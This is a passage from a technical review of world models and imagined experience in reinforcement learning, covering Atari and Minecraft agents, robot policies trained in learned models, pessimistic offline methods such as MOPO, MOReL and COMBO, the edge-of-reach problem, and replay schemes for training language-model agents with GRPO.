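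After two hours of play per game, IRIS had a mean score of 105% of the human level across 26 Atari games and beat people on 10 of them. Its median was below 30%, so a few very high scores raised the mean. A later version, Δ-IRIS, uses discrete tokens only for what the model cannot predict from the past. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) acknowledges that Δ-IRIS still uses the same number of tokens at every step, even when nothing unpredictable happens.

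DIAMOND uses a *diffusion model* instead of tokens, which *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues can lose visual details an agent needs. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in several passes until an image remains. DIAMOND's mean score on the same 26 games was 146%, then a record for agents trained entirely inside a world model. However, every imagined step requires several passes through a network that produces a whole image.

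### Dreamer 4 and recorded Minecraft play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the real game during training. The earlier DreamerV3 needed 1,400 hours of its own trial and error to find them.

Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and combines a Transformer with diffusion. It compresses each image into a latent state and then removes noise from the predicted state. A typical diffusion model makes 64 or more passes, but Dreamer 4 learns to take larger steps and needs only four, so a single graphics processor can run the imagined game at full speed. Training has three phases:

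1. The model learns to predict the recorded video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe.
3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts that begin from recorded moments. The main network stays frozen, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy from the second phase.

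In the third phase, the critic again learns from lambda-returns. The actor uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate, so subtasks with large returns do not dominate.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item.

| Agent | Stick | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
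|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, offline version | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 95.0 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation with Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation with the world model | 98.9 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show the same agent before and after the third phase, so the difference between them is the effect of imagination. Imagination made almost no difference to the easy items but raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. The agent also made that pickaxe faster, in 13 minutes instead of 17. The diamond result comes from seven episodes in 1,000, so the iron pickaxe result is better evidence.

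The world model helped even without imagined practice. An imitation policy built on it did better than one built on Gemma 3, which Google had trained on far more images and text. Learning to predict video of the game evidently gave the network features useful for playing the game.

VPT (video pretraining), OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, learned from the same recordings and 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the world model, because Dreamer 4 received a list of subtasks during the test and VPT did not. Without that list, an agent trained by imitation with the world model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes and an iron one in only 0.1%. A later version of VPT did find diamonds, after another 194,000 hours of practice in the real game.

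Dreamer 4's 0.7% is also not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode but had to craft items with the mouse, as a person does.

To test Dreamer 4's world model itself, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the imagined game, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

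Most of the training video does not need action labels. With labels for only 100 hours of the video, the model achieved 85% to 100% of the accuracy gain it got with labels for all of it, depending on the measure. This matters for robots because video of people handling objects is plentiful but rarely comes with the exact movements recorded as commands.

### Strong agents with weak world models

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues tested whether an agent's high score indicates that its world model is accurate. They trained five agents, froze each one's final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning method. They then tested each agent's original and new policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

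| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the agents had nearly mastered Pong, but new policies trained inside their world models failed to learn the game. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the differences are large. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy did worse than the original agent in 22 to 26, depending on the agent. This comparison left out DIAMOND because it would have taken too much computation.

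The models' faults became visible when an independent policy played in them. Balls vanished or changed direction for no reason, and in STORM the paddle did not respond properly to the actions. The original policies had produced consistent-looking games in the same models, so a test that uses the agent's own policy can miss serious errors.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can help an agent without being a good simulator. During normal training, the model only has to predict what happens near the current policy, and new real data keeps correcting it. A new policy starts outside that region and gets no corrections from real data, so it can learn behavior that works only in the model.

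To test whether continual correction explains the gap, they froze the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, and TWISTER was affected less. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results followed no clear pattern. Continual correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

Another possible cause is that the ball covers very few pixels, so a model can reconstruct almost the whole image without it. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on a fixed set of games with an extra penalty for errors around the ball. New policies then scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five models, although even the best averaged −1. STORM did not improve because its main fault was how it responded to actions. The remedy also requires a person to specify which object matters.

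An agent's score depends on the whole loop of acting in the environment, learning a model and practising inside it, so it gives little evidence of what the model could do alone. Anyone who plans to reuse a world model, or to train in it without further real data, has to test it separately. Dreamer 4 shows that a frozen model can still improve a policy, but that policy was first trained by imitation and then had to stay close to the imitation policy.

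### Changing one action in a real trajectory

Every agent described so far imagines new events after the starting state, including random ones that its actions do not affect. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, November 2026) proposed that an agent should instead take a real trajectory and predict how it would have differed with another action. A *counterfactual world model* makes this prediction while keeping the random events the same.

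Suppose an agent in a running game compares jumping with standing still. The average scores differ by 1 point, but random obstacles give each score a standard deviation of 10. If the agent imagines two separate games, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the effect of the jump. If both games contain the same obstacles, most of that variation cancels. The model also has less to predict, because it can copy the obstacles from the real game.

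Kim and colleagues' method, REINFORCE Look Back, compares the return of a real trajectory with the returns of several edited versions, and makes actions more likely if their return was higher than the average of the others. They proved that the updates are correct on average if the edited versions are exact. With three edited versions for each real trajectory, the updates are guaranteed to vary less than with separately imagined trajectories if the standard deviation of luck's effect is at least 3.8 times that of the part of each action's effect that depends on luck. The method therefore suits games where obstacles appear at random, but is less suitable where the best action depends heavily on the random event.

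The experiment used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. An ordinary diffusion model served as the counterfactual model. The agent works out which noise would have produced the real next image, then generates the image again from the same noise with a different action. Over 15 runs, policies trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for those trained on separately imagined games. The second group's results varied greatly, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the difference.

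A second proposal from the same month, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), proves that a model trained only on what happened is not enough to answer such questions, however much data it has. The paper adds the assumption that actions and disturbances act as separate forces, which lets the agent take the real outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres at full power and 6 at half power, but an unseen current holds it to 8 at full power. At half power it would have travelled about 8 + 6 − 10 = 4 metres. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining.

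Kim and colleagues' method does not conflict with this proof, because it does not need the true answer. Any account of the hidden randomness that matches the environment's probabilities gives updates that are correct on average.

### Robots that practise in a world model

In most recent robot experiments, as in Dreamer 4, the policy first imitates human demonstrations and then trains in a learned model. Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

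Imagined practice usually helps on real robots, but the gains vary widely. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *GroundedDream* reports a gain of 20 percentage points over imitation, using a world model trained on only 80 real robot trajectories. The gains were smaller in *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model also predicts touch. Average success rose from 59.1% to 70.8% for a strong starting policy and from 11.2% to 19.1% for a weak one. The weak policy remained at zero on two of the four tasks, which suggests that imagined practice does little for a policy that almost never succeeds.

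The quality of the world model makes a large difference to the policy trained in it. The most careful test is in *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), which trained one policy in an original world model and another in a version repaired with simulated examples of what different actions lead to. Each policy made 200 real attempts across four scenes. Both faced the same object positions, the order of attempts was random, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The policy trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5% of attempts, compared with 46.0% for the other. In the scene that required two steps in a row, the rates were 62% and 14%.

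*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its model, WorldSync, follows the robot's commands more closely than Ctrl-World does, and policies trained with it had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks. On two of them, training with Ctrl-World brought no improvement or made the policy worse. Each success rate comes from only 25 attempts, so a 12-point gap is a difference of three successes.

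Success in the model can predict success on the robot well. In *WoVR+* (2026), the two had a correlation of 0.97. But this was measured with only two policies on three tasks, so it may mostly reflect differences in task difficulty, which are easier to predict than which policy is better. Training on the model's successful trajectories raised success from 71% to 91% when attempts began from fixed positions, but only from about 73% to 77% when the positions varied.

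Yang, Lin and colleagues presented RISE in *Self-Improving Robot Policy with Compositional World Model* at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. RISE, too, improves vision-language-action models through imagined practice. *Embodied Intelligence Upgraded*, a forum post about the system, reports that the success rate rose from 50% to 85% at sorting moving bricks, from 40% to 85% at packing a soft bag and from 60% to 95% at assembling a box.

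A few robot policies have learned without demonstrations to imitate. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch inside a diffusion model learned from real robot data. A smaller latent model, similar to Dreamer's, ran alongside it and calculated how to adjust the actions, which would be difficult through the diffusion model. The policies then worked on real robots without further training. An arm pushed a T-shaped block into place, a humanoid grasped and lifted an object, and a four-legged robot pushed a cube. New policies had failed to learn Pong inside frozen models, but these robots had narrower tasks, and the diffusion model was built from the start to replace a simulator.

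## Imagined data when no new real data can be collected

A hospital cannot let a partly trained agent experiment on patients, but it may have years of treatment records. An agent that trains offline on fixed records like these never collects the transitions that would correct its model's errors. Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recorded play, kept its policy close to the players' behaviour, and most of the methods below also discourage the agent from going far beyond its data.

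### An action missing from the log

Suppose a slot machine has two levers. The log contains thousands of pulls of the left lever, which paid out half the time, and none of the right. A model trained on this log predicts that the left lever pays out 50% of the time. It has no data on the right lever, so its prediction there is arbitrary, say 70%. The right lever actually pays out 20% of the time.

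An agent that can still play will pull the right-hand lever, lose repeatedly and lower its estimate. An offline agent pulls it only in imagination, where the model predicts a payout 70% of the time. More training reinforces the mistake, and the finished policy earns 0.2 per pull instead of the 0.5 it would have earned from the left-hand lever. Underestimating the right-hand lever would have done less harm, because the agent would have kept to the left one. This asymmetry is the main argument for *pessimism*, which means assuming that unfamiliar actions are worse than the model predicts.

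*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested an example like this with an ensemble of models, which disagreed about ten times as much on the missing lever as on the familiar one. If the disagreement is 0.03 for the left lever and 0.3 for the right, subtracting it from the predictions gives 0.47 and 0.40, and the agent correctly chooses the left lever. But it would make the same choice even if the right lever paid out 90% of the time.

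### MOPO and the uncertainty penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to a fixed log. MOPO trains its model once and then replaces the imagined reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The argument for this penalty has four steps:

1. When the model mispredicts the next state, it changes the expected value of that state by some amount.
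2. The gap between the imagined and real returns is γ times the discounted sum of these amounts along the imagined trajectory.
3. If u is an upper limit on the model's error, each amount is at most c × u, where the constant c depends on how much values can vary.
4. Setting λ = γc and subtracting λu from every reward therefore gives an imagined return that is never higher than the real one.

The simulation lemma uses the model's largest error over all states and actions, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe as hard to achieve or assess in practice. MOPO's limit can differ from one state–action pair to the next, so a policy that stays where the model is accurate incurs little penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that the best policy under the penalised reward has a real return of at least

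η(π) − 2λε(π)

for every policy π, where η(π) is the real return of π and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along its imagined trajectories. One such policy is the one that collected the log. The model should be accurate along its path, so MOPO's policy should do at least nearly as well. The theorem does not require the log to cover everything, but if the best policy goes where data is scarce, its ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

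The theorem requires u to be a true upper limit on the model's error for every state and action, which nobody can check from the log alone. The theoretical λ can also be very large. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and u measures total variation, then λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest spread that any network in its ensemble predicts, and the designer chooses λ by hand. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate of the error has no theoretical guarantee.

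MOPO can still learn behaviour that the log does not contain. In one test, the log recorded HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, learning to run, and the researchers recalculated the rewards to favour jumping. The best logged trajectory had a return of 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4,017 and unmodified MBPO reached 2,971, while no model-free method got above 1,070. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

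### MOReL and the terminal state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state–action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. In the two-lever example, pulling the right lever would lead to HALT.

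MOPO allows a policy to take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the trajectory at the first unknown state-action pair. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cuts off unfamiliar transitions, but its terminal state gives a reward of zero. This deters the policy less than a penalty would, and could even attract it in a task where every step gives a negative reward.

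Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's return in the pessimistic model can exceed its real return only by an amount that depends on α and on errors in the predicted starting states. They also bounded how far MOReL's policy can fall short of the best one. Part of that bound is

2R / (1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where R is the largest reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy stays in known territory for 500 steps, this term is about 1.3. If it leaves after 100 steps, the term is 73.

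No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case, because a log that lacks the necessary actions does not show their results. Kidambi and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor when the log contains enough trajectories. With limited data, the guarantee is much weaker. An α of 0.01 adds 396 to the upper bound, almost twice the range of possible returns.

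The practical version of MOReL trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a chosen threshold. In tests on simulated robots, the pessimistic return never greatly exceeded the real one. Without the HALT state, performance often improved at first and then collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, a sign of model exploitation. Results also depended on which policy collected the log. On the four-legged Ant, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with the same amount from a random one.

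### COMBO and the pessimistic critic

MOPO and MOReL both rely on estimates of where the model is wrong. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MOPO's error estimate with the model's actual error on two tasks that required new behaviour. The estimate predicted the error poorly, probably because it relies on learned variance, which is unreliable where data is missing.

COMBO applies pessimism to the critic instead. It extends *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the values of actions missing from the log. COMBO trains its critic on real and imagined transitions and adds this term to the usual squared error:

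β ( average Q on imagined pairs − average Q on logged pairs )

Minimising this term lowers the values of pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises those of logged pairs. When the agent keeps its values in a table, each update becomes

Q(s, a) ← target − β [ ρ(s, a) − d(s, a) ] / m(s, a)

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in imagination, d is how often it occurs in the log, and m is its share of the critic's training data.

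Suppose the current policy pulls the right lever 80% of the time, half the training data is imagined, and β is 0.1. The right lever makes up 40% of the training data, so its value falls by 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.5. The left lever makes up the other 60%, and its value rises by 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.6, from 0.5 to about 0.63. The agent now prefers the left lever without having estimated any uncertainty. However, in this tabular version every pair missing from the log gets the same penalty, even if the model predicts some of them well.

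Yu and colleagues proved that if β is large enough, the average value the critic gives the policy at the start of a task is no higher than the true average. The values of individual states can still be too high. They also proved that, with high probability, COMBO's policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the log, minus an error term that grows with the model's bias and shrinks with more data. The proof assumes that the learned policy incurs a larger average penalty than the policy that collected the log.

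COMBO therefore needs no upper limit on the error at each pair, but the required β still depends on how wrong the model is. The researchers chose β with a rule that uses only the log. COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task. In another test, the agent had to learn to close a door from a log of a robot arm opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO, 43% for MOReL and 37% for CQL.

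### Benchmark scores since 2020

Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table shows early published scores averaged over 12 logs, in which policies of different quality control the robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC, unmodified | 4 |
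| MBPO, unmodified | 24 |
| Imitating the log | 25 |
| MOPO | 37 |
| CQL | 55 |
| MOReL | 64 |
| COMBO | 67 |

Imagined data helped even without pessimism. MBPO, which has no penalty, did much better than SAC, though only about as well as imitation. Adding the penalty, as MOPO does, did not help on every log. On the Hopper log that includes expert data, MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and imitation 112.

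Later methods have beaten all of these scores. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, published at ICML 2026, a pessimistic model-based method called VIPO has the best average, 83.6. MOPO is listed at 70.3, nearly twice its original score, while COMBO is still listed at its original 66.8. A newer version of the logs and better tuning probably explain most of MOPO's rise, so the table is a poor guide to which of the early methods is best.

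Ni and colleagues also follow the common practice of choosing some settings by testing policies in the real environment. An engineer who has only logged data cannot do this and may get worse results than those reported on the benchmark.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If model errors were the main difficulty, a perfect model should solve it. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. With no model error, every uncertainty penalty is zero, so methods that differ only in their penalty become identical. The researchers used the settings of MOBILE, a strong successor to MOPO, and compared MOBILE with their own method, RAVL. The table averages the scores over three D4RL logs for each robot.

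| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The perfect model ruined MOBILE's performance on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper logs, but did little harm on most of the HalfCheetah logs.

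Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. An *edge-of-reach* state is one the agent can reach on the last step of a rollout but cannot reach any earlier under any policy. Its value is used to compute the target for the state before it, but the agent never takes an imagined action there, so no update corrects that value.

Suppose the corridor robot's log contains only visits to A, and each rollout lasts two steps. The robot can reach B after one step and C after two, so C is an edge-of-reach state. If the value of C starts at 2, the agent sets Q(B, right) to 1.8 and Q(A, right) to 1.62, both more than twice their true values, even if the model's predictions are perfect. With a neural network, raising the values of A and B can also raise the value of C, which raises the targets again.

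Van Hasselt and colleagues had described the general danger of using values that the agent rarely updates. Hallucinated values are similar, but they can arise from states that do not exist, whereas state C is real and the model predicts it correctly.

Two further results support this explanation. Without a penalty, the critic's values on one Walker2d log grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them. The rewards in the imagined data stayed below 10, so false rewards in the model could not explain the values. In a simpler task of moving a point around a plane, the policy learned at first and then started heading for edge-of-reach states. Giving the agent the correct values for just those states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

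That correction requires knowing the true values. RAVL (reach-aware value learning) instead trains N critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

target = r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The critics' value estimates tend to be similar on states they have trained on and different on edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the values that no update has corrected. RAVL needs no estimate of the model's error, so it also works with a perfect model.

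The finding suggests that pessimism worked partly for a different reason than its designers believed. Model predictions are usually least certain far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Penalizing uncertain predictions therefore also discourages the agent from heading for states with untrained values. Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of penalty were correlated, and concluded that existing methods had addressed the edge-of-reach problem by accident. As models improve, uncertainty penalties shrink and this protection disappears.

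The result is consistent with the theorem behind MOPO, which assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the penalised model. Training on short rollouts may not find that policy. The result also does not directly cover COMBO, whose penalty remains even if the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues point out that models for the D4RL robots are unusually accurate. In a task that is harder to predict, an agent may need protection against both model errors and untrained values.

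### Longer rollouts instead of pessimism

A longer rollout also reduces the influence of the untrained value estimate at its end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps but 8% after 256. Ni and colleagues used this effect in NEUBAY, an agent with no uncertainty penalty. Its rollouts continue until the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data, and often last for hundreds of steps. Layer normalisation inside the models keeps the predicted states from growing without limit.

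NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL logs. When the researchers lowered the cut-off so that rollouts ended sooner, the average fell to 22.5 and the critic greatly overestimated values. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation. Contrary to the usual advice, it also favors longer rollouts, provided that the agent ends them when its models disagree.

NEUBAY treats each model in the ensemble as one possible version of the world and trains a policy that takes its past observations into account. With the two levers, the policy briefly tries the right lever when first used, then keeps whichever gives more reward. It loses a little if the right lever is worse but gains a lot if it is better. NEUBAY accordingly did well on many logs of poor behaviour, but it was weaker on logs that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. On a set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based method averaged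 64.9. Trying unfamiliar actions after training may also be unacceptable in a hospital.

### Enlarging a dataset with synthetic transitions

A generative model can also produce more data like the log's without following any policy. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) does this with SynthER, a diffusion model that generates a transition's state, action, reward and next state together. It samples each transition separately, so errors cannot build up over a rollout. SynthER enlarges each log to five million transitions, and an existing offline algorithm then trains on those instead of the originals.

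On full D4RL logs for the three robots, this made little difference. The average score rose from 59.0 to 60.0 with one algorithm and from 62.1 to 63.7 with another, and fell from 92.9 to 92.6 with a third. Most of these logs already contain at least a million transitions.

The benefit was much larger when data was scarce. With only 3% of a Walker2d log that included expert behaviour, agents trained on SynthER's data performed nearly as well as with the full log. Adding random noise to the real transitions, a simpler way to enlarge a dataset, helped much less. SynthER's transitions were generally further from the real ones than the noisy copies were, but matched the simulator's physics better.

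Synthetic data also made larger networks useful for TD3+BC, an algorithm that keeps its policy close to the logged actions. With a network about six times as large, its average score was 59.5 when trained on the original data and 65.9 when trained on synthetic data. The other two algorithms did not benefit from larger networks.

SynthER's samples follow the distribution of the log, so they cannot provide evidence missing from it. A million synthetic pulls of the left lever would give no information about the right one. The algorithm that trains on the data therefore needs its own way to avoid overvaluing actions missing from the log.

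### Training the actor while the critic stays frozen

De Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, proposed using imagined data to train only the actor. Their method, CGSE, starts with a policy and a critic trained on the log, and a latent world model that stays fixed. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a latent state from the log, or continue from the last state the model predicted.
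2. Draw 32 candidate actions from the original offline policy. Each candidate is a sequence of five robot commands.
3. Score each candidate by imagining two steps and adding up the critic's discounted values along the way.
4. Shift each candidate slightly in the direction that raises its score fastest, score it again and keep the best one.
5. Store the state and the chosen action, and train the actor to imitate a mixture of logged and generated actions.

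The critic never trains on imagined transitions, so an edge-of-reach state cannot corrupt its values. It can still misjudge an unfamiliar action, so CGSE allows only a small shift from the action the offline policy proposes. Model errors can also affect the actor, because a predicted state can become the starting point for the next action. By the end of training, about 71% of the stored data is generated by the model.

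De Freitas and colleagues tested CGSE on three simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images. The baseline used the same kind of policy and critic and the same total number of training updates, but trained only on logged data.

| Task | Logged data only | CGSE |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Handling several objects | 15.3% | 17.1% |
| Solving a button puzzle | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Average | 48.2% | 51.6% |

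Most of the gain came from the cube task. The other two gains are smaller than the baseline's variation between runs, and each figure averages only three runs.

When the critic also trained on the generated transitions, success on the cube task fell to 30.7%. This suggests that freezing the critic is important, although the comparison also changed several other parts of the training.

The world model may have contributed little. A version that improved actions with the critic alone, without imagining any steps, succeeded on 89.3% of cube attempts, compared with 90.9% for CGSE in the same test. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to 5.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After two steps, the model's prediction was also almost as far from the true latent state as two latent states typically are from each other. De Freitas and colleagues attribute most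 of the improvement to the critic's adjustment of the actions, and suggest that the weak world model limited the results on the two harder tasks.

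## Replay and simulated environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command, a search query or an instruction to click a button. The environment returns text, such as an error message or a web page, and the exchange continues until the task ends. Developers train these agents with reinforcement learning, but real experience is slow and expensive to collect, as it is in robotics.

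*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulties with WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop and a discussion forum. The researchers could run only four servers, so at most four agents could practise at once. Agents change the sites as they use them, so they had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some attempts failed to run properly, and WebArena's scoring program misjudged some tasks. On a live website, an agent could also delete something permanently.

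Standard training uses each batch of attempts for one round of updates and then discards it. Researchers have therefore returned to replay and learned models of the environment, but both work differently with language models.

### Why training favours fresh attempts

A common training algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, a program scores them, and attempt i receives an *advantage*

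Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward. The update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

DQN can learn from old transitions because it stores a separate value for each action, which GRPO does not. GRPO's update is an average over the attempts that the current policy would make, so attempts by an older policy give the wrong average. In principle, the trainer can correct this by multiplying each old attempt by an *importance ratio*, the attempt's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. But an attempt's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small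 changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole attempt is about 21,000, and that attempt would far outweigh the rest of the batch.

Practical versions apply the ratio ρ to each token separately and *clip* it. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) A )

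Clipping stops the update from raising the probability of a token in a good attempt once that token is 28% more likely than when the model wrote it, and from lowering the probability of a token in a bad attempt once it is 20% less likely. This limits how far an old attempt can move the policy, but does not correct for a different policy having produced it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that discarding old attempts is simpler and avoids this mismatch.

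### Replaying selected attempts

Yoo and colleagues store individual attempts and delete them after 10 training steps. Each batch contains all the fresh attempts plus half as many stored ones, drawn with probability proportional to the square root of |A|. The lone success in the example above is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be drawn as each failure. Unlike a temporal-difference error, an advantage cannot be updated without generating a whole new group.

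Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The largest model's gain is less certain than the other two because its results varied by one or two points between runs.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* stores whole episodes, including the environment's responses, and lowers their priority as they age. When the buffer is full, it deletes the episode with the lowest priority, which is usually an old one. Recalculating the priorities of 100,000 episodes takes at most a tenth of a second, so the system can do it every training round.

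Other methods mainly reuse successes. *ARPO* (2025) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, where successes are rare. If every attempt in a group fails, *ARPO* replaces one with a stored success at the same task, so the group still provides a training signal. *ExGRPO* (2025) selects past reasoning attempts that suit the model's current ability and mixes them with fresh ones. *RLEP* (2025) collects attempts from a fully trained model, then trains again from scratch with those attempts mixed in. This speeds up the second run but requires completing the first.

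Replay also reduces the time spent generating attempts, which is most of the training time in GRPO. *ReFlow* (2026) cautions that saving this time does not by itself guarantee better training overall.

### Replaying a whole training run

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested training a model only on stored attempts. They first trained a model on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, using a relative of GRPO, and saved every attempt. They then went back to the base model and repeated the updates on the saved attempts in the same order. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100, although the replay would have reproduced the first run if the arithmetic had been perfectly repeatable. With importance ratios, the replayed model's accuracy kept pace with the first run until about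 step 600 and then dropped sharply.

They trace the instability to subtracting the average reward. With fresh attempts, this has no effect on the average update. But once the copy differs slightly from the original, the subtraction pushes the two further apart. If the copy gives an answer a lower probability than the original did, the subtraction tends to lower that probability further.

Their remedy is to ignore the rewards and train the copy to predict all the saved attempts, right or wrong. With one update per batch, the copy stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original learning curve across four benchmarks. Training repeatedly on only the final batch, which holds 0.1% of the attempts, brought it within one point of the final performance on three benchmarks. On another benchmark, a smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come that close.

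The order of the batches mattered. When the copy was trained on them in reverse, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as it learned to imitate earlier and weaker versions of the original. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers rather than learning them. Their method can copy an improvement with little computation, but an earlier run still has to find it.

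### RODS and a buffer of tasks

*RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay buffer that stores tasks instead of transitions or attempts. The agent makes 16 new attempts each time it trains on a task, so its data is always fresh and the buffer saves no interaction. The buffer does reduce the waste of training on tasks that produce no useful advantages, either because the agent has improved enough to solve them every time or because it still cannot solve them.

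The agents in RODS call software functions over several turns of a conversation, and the reward is the fraction of turns they complete correctly. The system manages its tasks as follows:

1. It selects tasks with an average reward between 0.20 and 0.85, preferring those near 0.5.
2. A second language model writes new tasks that need a similar pattern of function calls but have a different story and different data. The system runs them in the environment's code to check that they work.
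3. New tasks join the pool only between passes through the data. Each addition is at most 20% of the current pool, which can hold up to 400 generated tasks.
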